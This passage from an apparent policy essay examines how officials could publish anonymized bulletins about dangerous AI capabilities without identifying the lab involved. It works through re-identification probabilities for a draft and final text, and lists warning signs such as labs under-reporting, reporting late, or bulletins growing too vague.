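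Together the ratios favour C by 18 to 1, which raises the probability of C from 20 percent to 82 percent. No single clue would have persuaded a careful reader. The result also confirms that the agents can find clues of this size.

Officials rewrite the text and choose to publish it on 31 March, the date of the regular quarterly bulletin. Readers know of new models at all four labs during the quarter, so the date does not point to any one of them. In the second week of March, officials give the new draft, mixed with four decoys, to 20 analysts who have not seen the first draft, and to AI in 100 fresh runs.

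| Lab | Bare statement | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 9% | 38% |
| B | 30% | 7% | 29% |
| C | 20% | 82% | 23% |
| D | 10% | 2% | 10% |

C's rise of 3 points corresponds to a ratio of 1.2 to 1, from the words "essential services". With 20 analysts, chance could hide a true rise of up to 10 points, which would break the 1.5 to 1 limit. The AI runs give the same average and reduce that maximum to about 6 points, or 1.4 to 1. No tester finds a conclusive document, so the text passes:

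> By March 2027, at least one AI system could break into simulated networks of the kind that run essential services, without human help and in most attempts. Operators should prepare for attackers to have similar tools within six months. This bulletin omits details that could identify developers.

The last sentence follows the Government Analysis Function's advice that an office should tell readers it has altered its figures but withhold the settings that would help them reverse the changes.

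C is fairly well hidden, even from its rivals. A knows it didn't reach the milestone, but it would give C a probability of only about 37 percent, behind B at 47 percent. B would wrongly suspect A most, at 54 percent, which is just above the ceiling. Even the bare statement would have led B to put A at 57 percent, so no wording would have fixed this. The publishing body had applied its ceiling only to outside readers, and should have told the labs this.

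The public lost a good deal of useful information. People outside the energy sector don't know that the model attacked a power company, and a water company might have prepared differently from an electricity company. Researchers can't judge how hard the test was. Forecasters know only that the ability existed by March, although C had it in January or soon after. Nobody can ask C's board how it controls the model. The news also came 50 days after the report, and on METR's trend, time horizons grow about 1.4-fold in that time.

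Even this protection may end in the summer. If C's launch report describes the same break-in, and the other labs have described nothing like it, readers might judge that match five times as likely if C reached the milestone as if another lab did. The probability they assign to C would then rise from 23 percent to 60 percent. C would already have disclosed the ability itself, so the match would mainly reveal when C had it.

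### Signs that a scheme is failing

A draft can pass its test while the scheme as a whole gets worse, because the test can't measure whether labs report honestly. The best check on reporting is to compare each lab's public launches with its earlier confidential reports, which officials can do without relying on the lab's word. If a lab releases a model with a dangerous ability that it never reported, it either missed the ability in testing or chose not to report it. Either possibility should worry the government.

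Late reports are easier to spot. Officials can record the number of days between a model's first internal use and the report, and look for reports that arrive just after a publication date, when the wait for the next publication is longest. A lab might also report on time but say less, replacing "6 of 10 attempts" with "some improvement on certain tasks". If officials have to ask a lab more follow-up questions every quarter, its lawyers may have started writing the reports. Chan and colleagues expect labs to omit or select weak results on research benchmarks, where good scores help promote their models. For dangerous capabilities, labs may be tempted to omit strong results instead, and may prefer not to run tests that would give them something to report.

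The publishing body should record how often the press names a company after a bulletin, how quickly, and whether it is right. If the press often names the right company, the anonymity isn't working, and if it often names the wrong one, the bulletins are harming other companies. A rise in records requests is another warning sign, since the cost of handling them helped end the electricity regulators' anonymized notices.

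Old statements also need retesting, because new facts can reveal which lab they describe. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that answered a researcher's yearly request for statistics about a programme three times and refused the fourth. By then, the programme had shrunk, a high-profile event had made people curious about its members, and the press had published more about them. A publishing body could rerun its AI agents on every past bulletin whenever a lab launches a model. It can't withdraw a statement that no longer passes, but it can warn the lab and stop using the kind of detail that identified it.

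The bulletin can also become too vague to be useful. Each time a lab is nearly identified, officials have a reason to cut another detail, until readers learn only that AI is advancing. To check for this, officials could ask hospitals and utilities every year what they changed because of the bulletin. If they changed nothing, the bulletin is protecting the labs without helping anyone prepare.
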